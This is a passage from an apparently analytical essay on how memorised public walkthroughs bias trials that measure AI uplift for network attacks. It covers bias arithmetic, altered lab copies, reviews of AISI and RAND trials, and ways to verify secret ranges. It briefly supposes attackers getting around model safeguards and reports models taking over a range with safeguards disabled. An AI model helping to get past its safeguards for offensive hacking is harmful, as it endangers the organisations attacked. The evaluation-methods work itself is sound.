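| New names and passwords | Remembered places can help, if the model recognizes the lab | Remembered facts about the lab are useless |

The versions should be equally hard for a newcomer, so the researchers would move each weakness only between accounts or machines that are otherwise alike. They would choose several arrangements at random, in case one is unusually easy, and attack each from beginning to end to confirm that it works.

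The difference in performance between the original lab and the fully altered one would be the total effect of recall. Comparing the two versions with new names would isolate the memory of where to look, which the search for non-causal steps can't detect. If a model did worst on the version with the published names and moved weaknesses, it was probably looking for the weaknesses in their original places.

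Suppose a model takes over the network in 70% of its runs on the original version and 50% of its runs on the fully altered one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 93 runs on each version, or roughly 370 in all. This would cost less than €750 per model at the price netidee reports. At the $72 to $125 per run that dos Santos reports, it would cost $27,000 to $46,000, still far less than a private range. Counting the steps completed in each run should reduce the number of runs needed, because it uses more of the information from failed runs.

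The researchers would begin with the two trained copies. If the copy that had read GOAD's walkthroughs did no better on the original lab than on the altered versions, either the experiment would be too insensitive to detect recall or recall would help little on this lab. They could distinguish between these explanations by questioning the copy about the walkthroughs, and by giving it a few of the answers to see whether its results improved.

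They would test the closed models that people use, with all web access blocked at the network level. They would then repeat the runs on the original lab with web access on and record every page the model requested. The extra successes would give an estimate of how much looking up answers adds to recall, and the records would show how many of those successes followed a visit to a walkthrough.

If current models did equally well on all four versions, and the copy trained on the walkthroughs did not, it would be hard to argue that recall of GOAD matters for those models. If current models' scores differed greatly between versions, any trial on the unaltered lab would need to correct for the difference. Either result would go out of date with the next generation of models, but even after publishing the old names and arrangement of weaknesses, evaluators could repeat the experiment with new names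 and a new random arrangement.

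## How recall changes the measured uplift

The experiment on four versions of GOAD would show how much a model's own results depend on recall. In an uplift trial, published solutions can help the control arm too, so the measured uplift could be too high or too low, depending on which arm gains more.

### A formula for the bias

Four numbers are enough to calculate how recall affects completion rates. Let p₁ be the share of participants who would succeed with AI on a target that nobody has written about, and p₀ the share who would succeed without AI. The true uplift is p₁ − p₀.

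Now suppose the trial uses a public lab that is otherwise just as hard. Some people who would have failed now succeed because a known solution rescues them. Let m₁ be the chance of such a rescue in the AI arm and m₀ the chance in the control arm. In the AI arm, a share 1 − p₁ would have failed, so the success rate rises to p₁ + m₁(1 − p₁). In the control arm it rises to p₀ + m₀(1 − p₀). Subtracting one from the other gives:

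Measured uplift = (p₁ − p₀) + m₁(1 − p₁) − m₀(1 − p₀)

The bias is everything after the first bracket, m₁(1 − p₁) − m₀(1 − p₀).

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. On an unseen target, 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, so the true uplift is 10 percentage points. On the public lab, a known solution rescues a quarter of the people in the AI arm who would have failed (m₁ = 0.25). The result then depends on how often the control arm finds solutions:

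| Chance of rescue in the control arm (m₀) | AI arm succeeds | Control arm succeeds | Measured uplift | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 20% | 27.5 points | +17.5 |
| 0.10 | 47.5% | 28% | 19.5 points | +9.5 |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 40% | 7.5 points | −2.5 |

The model and its recall of the lab are the same in all three rows. The measured uplift varies by 20 points only because the control arm differs in how often it finds walkthroughs.

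In the last row, both arms have the same chance of rescue, but the uplift still shrinks because the control arm has more failures to rescue. If m₁ and m₀ both equal m, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by 1 − m. The two effects cancel when m₀ is about 0.22. If m₀ rose above about 0.34, the measured uplift would be negative, and AI would appear to make people worse at hacking. This could happen because people with a chatbot may ask it for help instead of searching the web and finding a complete guide.

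The rescue rate m₁ is lower than the rate at which the model recalls the lab. Recall doesn't count as a rescue if the participant would have succeeded anyway, or if they can't carry out what the model suggests. If the model recalls the solution for half of the people who would have failed, and half of those can use it, m₁ is 0.25. The formula also leaves out people misled by the model's false recall, who should be fairly rare on an unaltered lab.

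Researchers who count steps can apply the formula to each step by defining the four numbers as the chances of getting at least that far. A single recalled password might help people who were stuck at the third step but could do the rest unaided, so the bias would also appear at every later step. Recall biases time more easily than completion, because it can speed up people who would have succeeded anyway without changing the completion rate. A trial on a public lab could therefore get the uplift in completion about right and still exaggerate the uplift in speed.

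### The control arm's web access

Keeping walkthroughs away from the control arm is an obvious precaution, but it would increase the bias in the example. If walkthroughs found online were turning 10% of would-be failures in the control arm into successes, blocking access to them would raise the bias from 9.5 points to 17.5.

Blocking walkthroughs in both arms is fairer, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI arm still benefits from the model's recall. Suppose that searching for walkthroughs rescues 10% of those who would otherwise fail in each arm. The model's recall must then rescue about 17% of the remainder in the AI arm to bring m₁ up to 0.25. With walkthroughs blocked for everyone, m₀ falls to zero and m₁ falls to about 0.17. The measured uplift is then 21.7 points, slightly further from the true uplift than the 19.5 points measured with the web open.

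Researchers should still block walkthroughs rather than leave them available and hope that the errors cancel. Nobody would know m₁ and m₀ in advance, so the errors would cancel only by luck. With walkthroughs blocked, any remaining bias must come from the model, where researchers can look for it with the methods for detecting recall.

The control arm's web access also affects the measured uplift. Someone who attacks a real company without AI can search the web for techniques but won't find a walkthrough of the company's network. The control arm should imitate this situation, so researchers should block solutions and leave the rest of the web open. If they cut off the web entirely, p₀ might fall from 20% to, say, 12%, and the trial would compare AI assistance with no help at all. On a private range, researchers can get the right comparison by giving both arms ordinary web access.

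Uplift studies vary a lot in what they give the control group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields that included biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Some of these studies limited the control group to basic web search or tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. The interviewees pointed out that uplift is always relative to some existing technology, and readers can misinterpret an estimate if the researchers don't make this explicit. For a trial on a public lab, a full description of the control condition would include whether participants could reach the lab's solutions and how many did.

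Browser records can help researchers estimate how many people in the control arm would have succeeded without a walkthrough. Suppose that 28 of 100 people in that arm succeed, and the records show that 10 of the 28 had opened a working walkthrough. Some of those 10 might have succeeded anyway, so the number who would have succeeded without one is between 18 and 28, and researchers can report the uplift at both ends of that range. They shouldn't drop the 10 from the analysis, because people who look for a walkthrough probably differ from those who don't. The AI arm has no equivalent record, since researchers often can't tell from a transcript whether the model recalled a solution or worked it out.

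Control participants may also use AI in secret. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, especially when the control group has the internet, because a patient who doesn't receive a drug usually can't get it elsewhere. A control participant who uses a chatbot benefits from the model's recall as well as its skill. If a tenth of the control group did this and benefited as much as the AI group, measured uplift would shrink by a tenth.

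Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, which should work about as well against walkthroughs as against chatbots. Researchers can issue restricted laptops, block sites on the network, monitor what participants use, and keep the two groups apart. They can also offer an amnesty after the trial, so that participants who broke the rules can admit it without penalty and have their data excluded. Several interviewees thought it was important to give participants a reason to comply instead of relying on catching them. Excluding people who confess has the same drawback as excluding those who opened a walkthrough, so it's better to report the results with and without their data.

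### Very easy and very hard targets

If nearly everyone can break into the target unaided, few participants fail, so a recalled solution can change few outcomes. Recall then hardly affects the result, but only because there is little uplift to measure. Suppose 97% of participants succeed with AI and 95% without. If recalled solutions turn 25% of the failures in the AI arm alone into successes, the measured uplift rises by less than one point.

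The formula predicts the largest bias on hard targets, because almost everyone in the AI arm would fail without the model's recall. Suppose that, without recall, 2% of people would succeed with AI and 1% would succeed without it. If recall lets a quarter of the other 98% in the AI arm succeed, the measured uplift is 25.5 points, while the true uplift is one point.

On a very hard target, though, the rescue rate may also be close to zero, because a novice with the right instructions may still be unable to carry them out or may run out of time. Almost everyone in both arms then fails, and the trial shows no uplift and no sign of recall, even if the model repeated part of the walkthrough in every conversation. The bias can reappear in the next trial if a better model explains the solution more clearly or an AI agent carries it out.

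The biology trial described earlier had this kind of floor. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of people with an LLM completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both groups could read as much as they liked about laboratory methods, but reading evidently wasn't enough for most of them to complete the workflow.

A floor does let researchers put an upper limit on how many people known solutions rescued. Apart from chance, the AI arm's measured completion rate can't be lower than m₁, because everyone a solution rescues counts as a success. If only 3% of the AI arm completes a chain, known solutions can't have rescued many people to the end, though they might still have helped people through the early steps.

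When too few participants finish a task to compare groups, researchers usually count the steps each person completes. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, which the researchers had divided into steps and experts had checked. People who received help with code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A trial of this size would have had little chance of detecting a difference in completion on hard tasks. But step counts also pick up progress that comes from a model recalling a lab's published solution, so counting steps in a trial on a public lab would make it more sensitive to both true uplift and bias from recall.

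As models improve, the direction of the bias may change. Suppose 95% of people succeed on an unseen target with a new model and 20% succeed without it, a true uplift of 75 points. Recall adds very little to the AI arm's success rate because almost everyone in that arm would succeed anyway. If walkthroughs enable a quarter of the people who would otherwise fail in each arm to succeed, the control arm's success rate doubles to 40% and the measured uplift falls to about 56 points. With a very capable model and a control arm that can search freely, contamination is therefore more likely to understate uplift than to exaggerate it, which is the main concern of critics of public labs.

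### Measuring the bias with four groups

Researchers could measure the bias directly by running two trials at once. They would randomly assign people to work with or without AI, and to attack either a public lab or a private range of equal difficulty. With the numbers from the earlier example and m₀ = 0.10, the four groups would have these success rates:

| | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
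| Public lab | 47.5% | 28% | 19.5 points |
| Private range | 30% | 20% | 10 points |

The 9.5-point gap between the two uplifts is the bias. With this design, nobody has to decide which suggestions in a transcript came from memory. It also captures every way a published solution helps, including ways the researchers haven't thought of.

Measuring the gap this way takes many participants, because it combines four success rates, each of which is uncertain. For *n* people in each group, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/*n* over the four groups, where p is the group's success rate. With 160 people, or 40 in each group, the margin is about 28 points. A trial whose estimate matched the true gap would report 9.5 points, plus or minus 28, which is consistent with a large bias in either direction. Reporting no significant effect of contamination would therefore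 be accurate but give readers almost no information.

Researchers need about 2,850 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9.5 points at the 5% significance level. An ordinary trial on the private range alone needs about 580 to detect the true uplift of 10 points. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. At eight hours each, 2,850 people would spend a total of 22,800 hours on the task.

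Researchers who only want to study the model's recall can block walkthroughs in all four groups. In the example, this raises the gap to 11.7 points and lowers the required sample to about 1,800 people. Counting steps should reduce the sample further.

A larger saving is possible if each person attacks more than one target. In EURECOM's reverse-engineering study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), 48 people, half of them novices, each solved one challenge with an LLM and one without. The researchers built the two challenges to match in size, complexity and difficulty. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in talent, which is large among hackers.

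To measure recall, each participant could stay in one arm and attack both a public lab and a private range, in random order. If participants' results on the two targets had a correlation of 0.5, about 720 participants would be enough to detect the 9.5-point gap. That is still a very large trial, and everyone would have to complete two long sessions. People would also learn from the first network and do better on the second. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly over the two targets but doesn't remove it. The effect may also be stronger in the AI arm if working with the model helps people learn.

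It is difficult to make the two targets equally hard. If the private range were harder, so that the true uplift was 5 points there and 10 on the public lab, the gap would be 14.5 points, and about a third of it would come from the difference in difficulty. Equal success rates in the two control groups would suggest equal difficulty only if the researchers had kept solutions away from the people attacking the public lab. Even then, a model might help more on one network than on the other. An altered copy of the public lab, with new names and moved weaknesses, is probably a better comparison than an unrelated private range.

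### Cheaper substitutes

Running models alone, as in the four-version experiment on GOAD, is the most practical substitute. If a model does no better when the published solution still applies, recall is unlikely to matter much for people who use that model. If it does better, researchers still have to work out how that affects the results of people using it.

Recall can matter less when the person prompts the model poorly. In their campus competition, Tang and colleagues found that participants often limited performance by writing poor prompts and leaving out context the model needed. AI agents working alone avoided these problems. A vague question doesn't identify the lab, so a novice may never trigger the model's recall of it. More experienced participants gave the model more technical detail, which should make recall more likely. Recall might therefore help skilled people more than beginners,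 although skilled people also need it less.

A person can also increase the effect of recall, for example by telling the model the lab's name if they know or guess it. Less experienced people in the competition tended to ask for an answer repeatedly until something worked, and each request gives the model another chance to produce a remembered detail.

Tang and colleagues also found that some challenges were hard for people and easy for agents, and others the reverse. For example, agents struggled with challenges that required a lot of interaction with the environment. So researchers can't use agents to confirm that a public and a private target are equally hard for people.

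Model-only runs have no control arm either, and half of the bias formula concerns the control arm. A team could estimate m₀ with two small studies. In the first, people get a description of the lab and an hour to find a solution online, without attacking anything. In the second, people get the walkthrough and attack the lab. Suppose 20% find a solution in the first study, and 60% succeed in the second, compared with 20% who succeed without the walkthrough. The walkthrough then lets half of those who would have failed succeed (40 points out of 80), so m₀ is about 0.10 (20% × 50%). With 40 people in the second study, the margin of error on the 60% is about 15 points, which is rough but enough to distinguish a serious problem from a negligible one. Another group with both the walkthrough and the model would show the most that recall could achieve in the AI arm.

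Comparing scores on public and private targets also can't reveal recall when a model scores 100% on both or zero on both. The strongest models may succeed on every target. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes AISI's test of a private range called Zero Energy, which has three Active Directory forests and no planted attack path. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research domain in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

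The result is good evidence that the newest models can attack a company-like network when there is no solution to remember. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a participant with an eight-hour limit would usually have run out of time before the model finished. AISI also noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, which model-only runs can't show.

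Competitions provide data on people at little cost, and new challenges keep m₁ and m₀ low, but without random assignment the difference between the groups still isn't p₁ − p₀. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) presents Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition as evidence that AI mainly helps experienced teams, whereas RAND's randomized trial found larger uplift among novices. Both could be right, because teams that entered an AI agent in a competition are very different from people who were given a chatbot by a researcher.

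### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

AISI commissioned the trial, which RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 participants, half with AI and half without. Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, including three complete attack chains. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

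On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

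An uplift of 18 points could still be due to chance, because the groups were small. If about half the participants were novices, each arm had roughly 40 of them. With completion rates of, say, 38% and 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. Sampling error of that size could easily exceed any bias from recall, but a larger trial would reduce only the sampling error.

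To judge the bias, a reader needs to know whether the challenges were new and what each arm could reach on the web. In their summary of the trial, Aguirre and colleagues don't state either. They describe the control groups as having no AI access, which leaves open whether those participants had a search engine. The interpretation of the 18 points depends on the answers:

- If the challenges were new and stayed unpublished during the trial, the models had no solutions to recall and nobody could look one up. The estimate is then uncertain only for the ordinary reasons, whatever web access people had.
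- If solutions existed and the control arm couldn't reach them, the estimate is probably too high.
- If solutions existed and both arms could search for them, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

Contamination could even produce the difference in measured uplift between novices and technical participants. Suppose that AI gave no true uplift to anyone, and that 20% of novices and 60% of technical participants would have completed the easiest chain on their own. Suppose also that, among those who would have failed, recall let 22.5% of each group succeed in the AI arm, while 10% of technical participants and no novices found a solution online in the control arm. The measured uplift would be 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, as in the trial. These rates are invented, but they show why the published figures alone can't rule out recall.

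Two other findings are modest evidence against recall, and fit a model that could teach reasonably well but had no solutions to give. First, almost everyone failed to complete the harder chains. The AI arm's completion rate is an upper limit on m₁, so hardly anyone can have finished those chains with the help of a known solution. Second, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. A model that could recall the whole solution should also have helped the people who reached the later stages.

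Refusals complicate this reading, because a model might have been able to provide more information than it did. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. A refusal lowers both p₁ and m₁. If an attacker found a way around the safeguards, true uplift and recall might both be higher than in the trial.

The models may also have changed while the trial was running. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests between when a study was planned and when it was run, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. An update can also include newer training data. In a five-month trial that uses several models, m₁ is then an average over models with different levels of recall, and it could be low even if one model recalled the challenges well.

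### The 2026 retest

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run scripts itself. Sperisen and colleagues report that it solved every challenge in under an hour, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, for less than $20 in total. The human participants, who had up to eight hours and access to the chatbots of August 2025, almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond novices and fairly skilled users a year earlier.

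This result is striking, but it isn't an estimate of uplift. The retest used different models, replaced the chatbot with an agent, and no longer involved the people who had typed the commands in the trial. It had no new control arm, and the researchers operated the tool. Novices with Claude Code might do nearly as well, since the prompts were so simple, but that would need to be tested.

It also matters whether the models had been exposed to the challenges before. In their summary, Sperisen and colleagues don't report any check that would rule this out. There are several ways it could have happened:

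- The challenges or their solutions may have been public before the trial, in which case the models could have trained on them.
- Participants may have described the challenges online after the trial, or the providers may have kept the conversations. The trial used two earlier Claude models, so Anthropic's servers had processed some of these conversations. But the retest describes capabilities as of April 2026, only about three months after the trial ended, which left little time for any of this material to reach the training data of a released model.
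- Claude Code may have had web access during the retest and looked something up. The summary gives no details of the network settings.
- A model may have found traces of earlier attempts on the machines.

The last of these did happen when one model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attackers, who could use AI to exploit systems that somebody else has already broken into and the owner hasn't fully repaired. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that at least one run didn't start from a clean machine, so its measured time and cost understate what the model would have needed on its own.

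Earlier exposure is probably not the main explanation for the retest result. Opus 4.6 also completed half of the 32 steps on average in The Last Ones, a private AISI range with no published solution, so it clearly had considerable skill without one. One would expect a model with that skill to improve greatly on the chatbots of 2025. Exposure could still explain part of the gap between doing well and solving everything in under an hour.

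Recall could now distort an uplift trial most on the harder chains. In 2025, its effect there was hidden because almost nobody could finish those chains, even with help. If RAND repeated the trial with Claude Code, the control arm would presumably still fail and the AI arm might nearly always succeed, giving a measured uplift close to 100 points. It would be the same whether the agent had worked out the attacks or remembered them.

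RAND could check this without recruiting anyone. It could rebuild the machines before each run, switch off web access, and give Claude Code copies of the challenges with new names and passwords and with the weaknesses in different places. Most of the cost would come from altering the challenges, since the model fees would be trivial. If Claude Code solved the altered copies as quickly as the originals, earlier exposure would be unlikely to explain much of its success.

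## How others can check a study whose target is secret

RAND could test Claude Code on altered copies of its challenges because it has the originals. Outsiders reviewing a trial on a private range would have no originals to alter. They could check the arithmetic in the published report, but they couldn't inspect the network to see whether its builders had copied an old lab, left in a shortcut or scored the steps wrongly.

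### Rerunning, repeating and inspecting

Outsiders can check a trial by rerunning it on the same target with new participants, repeating it on a new target built to the same specification, or inspecting the original target and the records of what people did. They can do all three with GOAD, and Happe and Cito's replication report explains how to build the network. When the target is secret, only people who have it can rerun the trial, and only people the owner admits can inspect the target and records. Others can still repeat the trial on a new target if the team has described the original well enough for them to build one like it.

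A rerun on the same range can expose a lucky result or a careless experimenter, but it keeps every fault in the range. If the first participants could skip half the route through an unplanned shortcut, so can the next ones. A repeat on a new target avoids this and better tests whether the result applies beyond one network. But if the second result is different, nobody can be sure whether the people, the model or the network caused the change. Inspection most directly shows whether a target was new, because an inspector can trace where its scripts and software came from.

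Reruns and repeats are also hard to interpret when trials are small. Suppose the true completion rates are 35% with AI and 15% without, and each arm has 40 people. The uplifts measured in two such trials on identical ranges would differ by at least 9 percentage points about half the time, through chance alone. A second trial of this size could add to the evidence that AI helps, but it would be a poor test of whether the first team's range was flawed, whereas a competent inspector might find the flaw in a few days.

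A team that keeps its range secret can still give outsiders a good deal to work with:

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What they must take on trust | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Whether the range suits the study's claims, and whether a similar range gives similar results | That the range fits its description | Classes of technique and their rough order |
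| Fingerprint published before the trial | After release, that the files are the ones the team registered | That participants attacked this range, and that it was new and well made | Nothing, if the team prepares it properly |
| Independent custodian | That someone outside the team built the range and got similar results | The custodian's honesty and skill | The whole range to another organization, and possibly to a model provider |
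| Release after retirement | Almost everything about the range, but late | That nothing leaked before the release | Everything, which ends the range's use as a private target |
| Public sister range | How such a range works, how hard it is and how the team scores it | That the private range resembles it | The builders' habits and favourite tricks |
| Redacted logs and participant-level data | The analysis, and some signs of recall | That the records are complete and the redactions honest | Parts of the route, and possibly participants' identities |

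### Describing a range without giving it away

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep a test's content private but publish what it measures and the evidence that it measures it. One example they give is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. An equivalent study for a private range would compare people's scores on it with their results in professional penetration tests.

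Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content, because developers can tune a model to a known formula. An uplift trial has less reason to hide its scoring rules, because a developer gains little from knowing that the trial counts steps without knowing what the steps are.

A useful specification would give the number of machines and steps, the class of technique at each step, the defences, and the tools and web access each arm had. It would also list the sources of the builders' scripts and software. A paragraph like this in RAND's summary would have settled whether its challenges were new.

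Readers also need some measure of difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a public method for scoring a whole attack, from first access to the theft of data, though it is only at version 0.5. Human results are easier to interpret. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find much easier than AI systems do, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public. Readers therefore know, without seeing the hidden puzzles, that people can solve them. For a cyber range, the team could publish how long several experts took on each step and how widely their times varied.

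A second team needs more than a list of techniques to build a target of the same difficulty, because finding a password in a file might take five minutes or five hours. But if the first team publishes enough detail to show how hard each step is, it has almost published a walkthrough. It could instead share a detailed plan in confidence, or the second team could work from the public list and adjust its own range until experts took about as long on each step as they had on the original.

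*Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent for building matched networks. Participants did each trial twice, so the researchers needed sets of networks that were experimentally consistent but had different contents. They used language models to write the files on the machines instead of using existing datasets, which a participant might recognize. A team that copies this method for an uplift trial should use a different model from the one in the AI arm, since a model may easily guess names and passwords that it generated.

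### Fingerprints

A team can keep its range secret during a trial and still let others check later that it hasn't altered the files. Before the trial, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string that a computer calculates from the files. SHA-256, a common method, gives a string of 64 characters however large the file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. When the team releases the files, anyone can recalculate the string and compare it with the published one.

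The team should add a long random number, called a salt, to the files before calculating the fingerprint. Without the salt, someone who suspected that the range was GOAD with a few changes could make likely versions and compare their fingerprints with the published one. The team keeps the salt secret until it releases the range.

The fingerprint should cover the finished machines as well as the scripts that build them, because scripts often download components that change. It should also cover the solution, the list of steps and the scoring rules. Otherwise a team that saw the AI arm do well in one part of the network could divide that part into more steps and report a larger uplift.

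A matching fingerprint proves only that the files stayed the same. It does not prove that the range was secret, because a team could publish the fingerprint of GOAD, which is public, or of a range whose solution had been on a forum for a year. It also does not prove that the range was any good, or that participants attacked a network built from those files.

A dishonest team could also register several designs, run trials on all of them and later reveal only the one with the result it liked. A registry can guard against this by allowing only one fingerprint per study and listing every registration under the team's name. The registry, or several independent ones, must also certify the date of each registration.

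In practice, teams find faults after they have frozen a design. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an as yet untested scheme for a sealed examination of language models, in which organizers publish a fingerprint of the encrypted tasks and release everything after scoring. If the organizers find a scoring bug, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every model. But researchers can't repeat a human trial with participants who have already seen the network. A team that repairs its range during a trial should publish a second fingerprint with an explanation, and report the results from before and after the repair separately.

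### One disclosed challenge, and why the choice should be random

Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, has disclosed part of a private test while continuing to use the rest. In December 2025 it reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that success rates on its hardest private tasks had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular promised a full explanation of one challenge and published it a day later.

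The challenge, Spell Bound, requires the attacker to find a mathematical weakness in an unusual digital signature scheme and exploit it within two minutes. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes the scheme, the intended solution and where earlier models failed. OpenAI's o1, for example, concluded that the calculation was impossible in the time allowed. GPT-5.2 Thinking identified the weakness by its 21st turn and needed about 400 more turns to get specialist software working.

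An expert can judge from this account that Spell Bound is difficult and that Irregular invented the scheme for the challenge. The account is much better than a success rate alone. But Irregular chose the example itself, and in the post it thanks OpenAI, whose model it had tested, for its reviews. One impressive challenge is weak evidence about the quality of the others, and it can't confirm the 60% figure.

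Irregular also gave up Spell Bound as a private task, since developers may train later models on the post. It could still make some use of the challenge by comparing new models' results on it with their results on equally hard private challenges. A growing advantage on Spell Bound would suggest that models were benefiting from the published solution.

A random draw would remove the suspicion that the owner picked its best example. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to do this without trusting the owner to make the draw. The owner first registers a salted fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public network publishes a new random number every few seconds, and one published after registration determines which items the owner must reveal. Anyone can then check that the owner revealed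 the right items and hadn't changed them. The method requires at least one of the servers to record the time honestly.

An owner who can secretly repeat the random draw has a better chance of hiding bad items. Suppose an owner has 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must open a tenth, chosen at random. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time. If the owner can make five draws and publish the best, the chance of hiding all ten rises to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore require the owner to use a name agreed in advance, under which an honest server accepts only one set of fingerprints. They haven't yet used the system in a real audit.

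A team running an uplift trial with one range can't safely open a random tenth of the range's files, because they might reveal the route. But it could open some of the trial's session records to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Suppose there are 120 records and 12 are drawn at random. If the team has misreported 20 of the 120, the auditor has a 90% chance of receiving at least one of those. If it has misreported six, the chance is only 48%. Records that the team left out from the start can't be drawn, so the auditor should also check that every person in the original random assignment has a record.

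### Custodians

An independent custodian can check the whole range, not just samples. It receives the files before the trial, confirms that they match the fingerprint, builds the network and attacks it from beginning to end. Afterwards it can run the same models on the range or recruit people to repeat the trial. Repeating the trial would cost about as much as the original, excluding the range, so most custodians would probably run only the models, which would check the network and the models' abilities but not the uplift.

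The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition software in a similar way. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation. It publishes its protocols and detailed results. Truong and colleagues say NIST is credible partly because it has no commercial stake in the outcome.

The ARC Prize Foundation does the same for AI models. It runs selected models on a hidden test set itself because, it says, self-reported scores are hard to compare. Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the developer's servers, so ARC Prize calls this set "semi-private", even though it requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes another 120 tasks, kept for the final scoring of the competition, as "theoretically free from leakage". Uplift researchers should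 adopt the same distinction and call a private range semi-private once a custodian has rerun a closed model on it.

New hardware may eventually reduce this exposure. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its memory so that even its operator can't read the contents. The prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium that had held them in reserve and never given them to a model. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit evaluation institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers.

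AVERI still had to trust Google, because the enclave was in Google's own cloud, some of the model's code was proprietary and closed to inspection, and Google's services signed and verified the report of which software was running. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, and Trask and colleagues leave larger models, which need many processors, to future work. For now, a custodian that wants to test the best closed models will usually have to rely on a no-retention agreement.

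#### The dispute over FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't disclose who has access to its problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that also uses the benchmark to test OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns these problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch acknowledged that it hadn't communicated the relationship clearly enough and that this had raised concerns among contributors.

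According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had many of FrontierMath's problems and solutions before it announced o3's results. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. In the discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he said that Epoch's contract limited what it could disclose, but accepted that Epoch should have insisted on telling contributors.

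None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and the holdout set became the main safeguard. If an AI developer pays for an uplift trial, the team running it should expect the same suspicion. Before the trial starts, the team can publish the names of its funders, the range's owner and everyone who has seen the solution. It can also put the access terms in writing and withhold the range from the developer.

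### Retirement and sister ranges

Once a team releases a retired range, outsiders can rerun the trial and inspect the network. They can also search old forum posts for the range's machine names or route, but they can't search a provider's private logs for a leak.

The owner may keep delaying the release, particularly if the range would embarrass it. The team can prevent this by setting the date in advance and instructing the custodian to release its copy on that day. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or partly redacting tasks that would help attackers. Most of a range should be safe to publish, because its passwords and custom programs exist nowhere else. If it contains an unpatched flaw in a real product, the team should hold that part back until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

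Delaying the range's release weakens the check. By the time the range is public, the provider may have withdrawn the model that participants used, so outsiders could rerun the control arm but not the AI arm. A government may also have acted on the result a year earlier.

Outsiders can start checking sooner if the team releases a sister range, a second network built to the same specification. ARC Prize does something similar by publishing one set of puzzles and hiding others. People can attack the sister range, test the scoring and look for poor workmanship. To show that the two ranges are alike, the team could build both before the trial and use a public random draw to choose which one the participants attack. The team would then have little reason to build one more carefully than the other, because it wouldn't know which one it would publish. However, a second range could add a lot to the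 budget.

### Logs and data about participants

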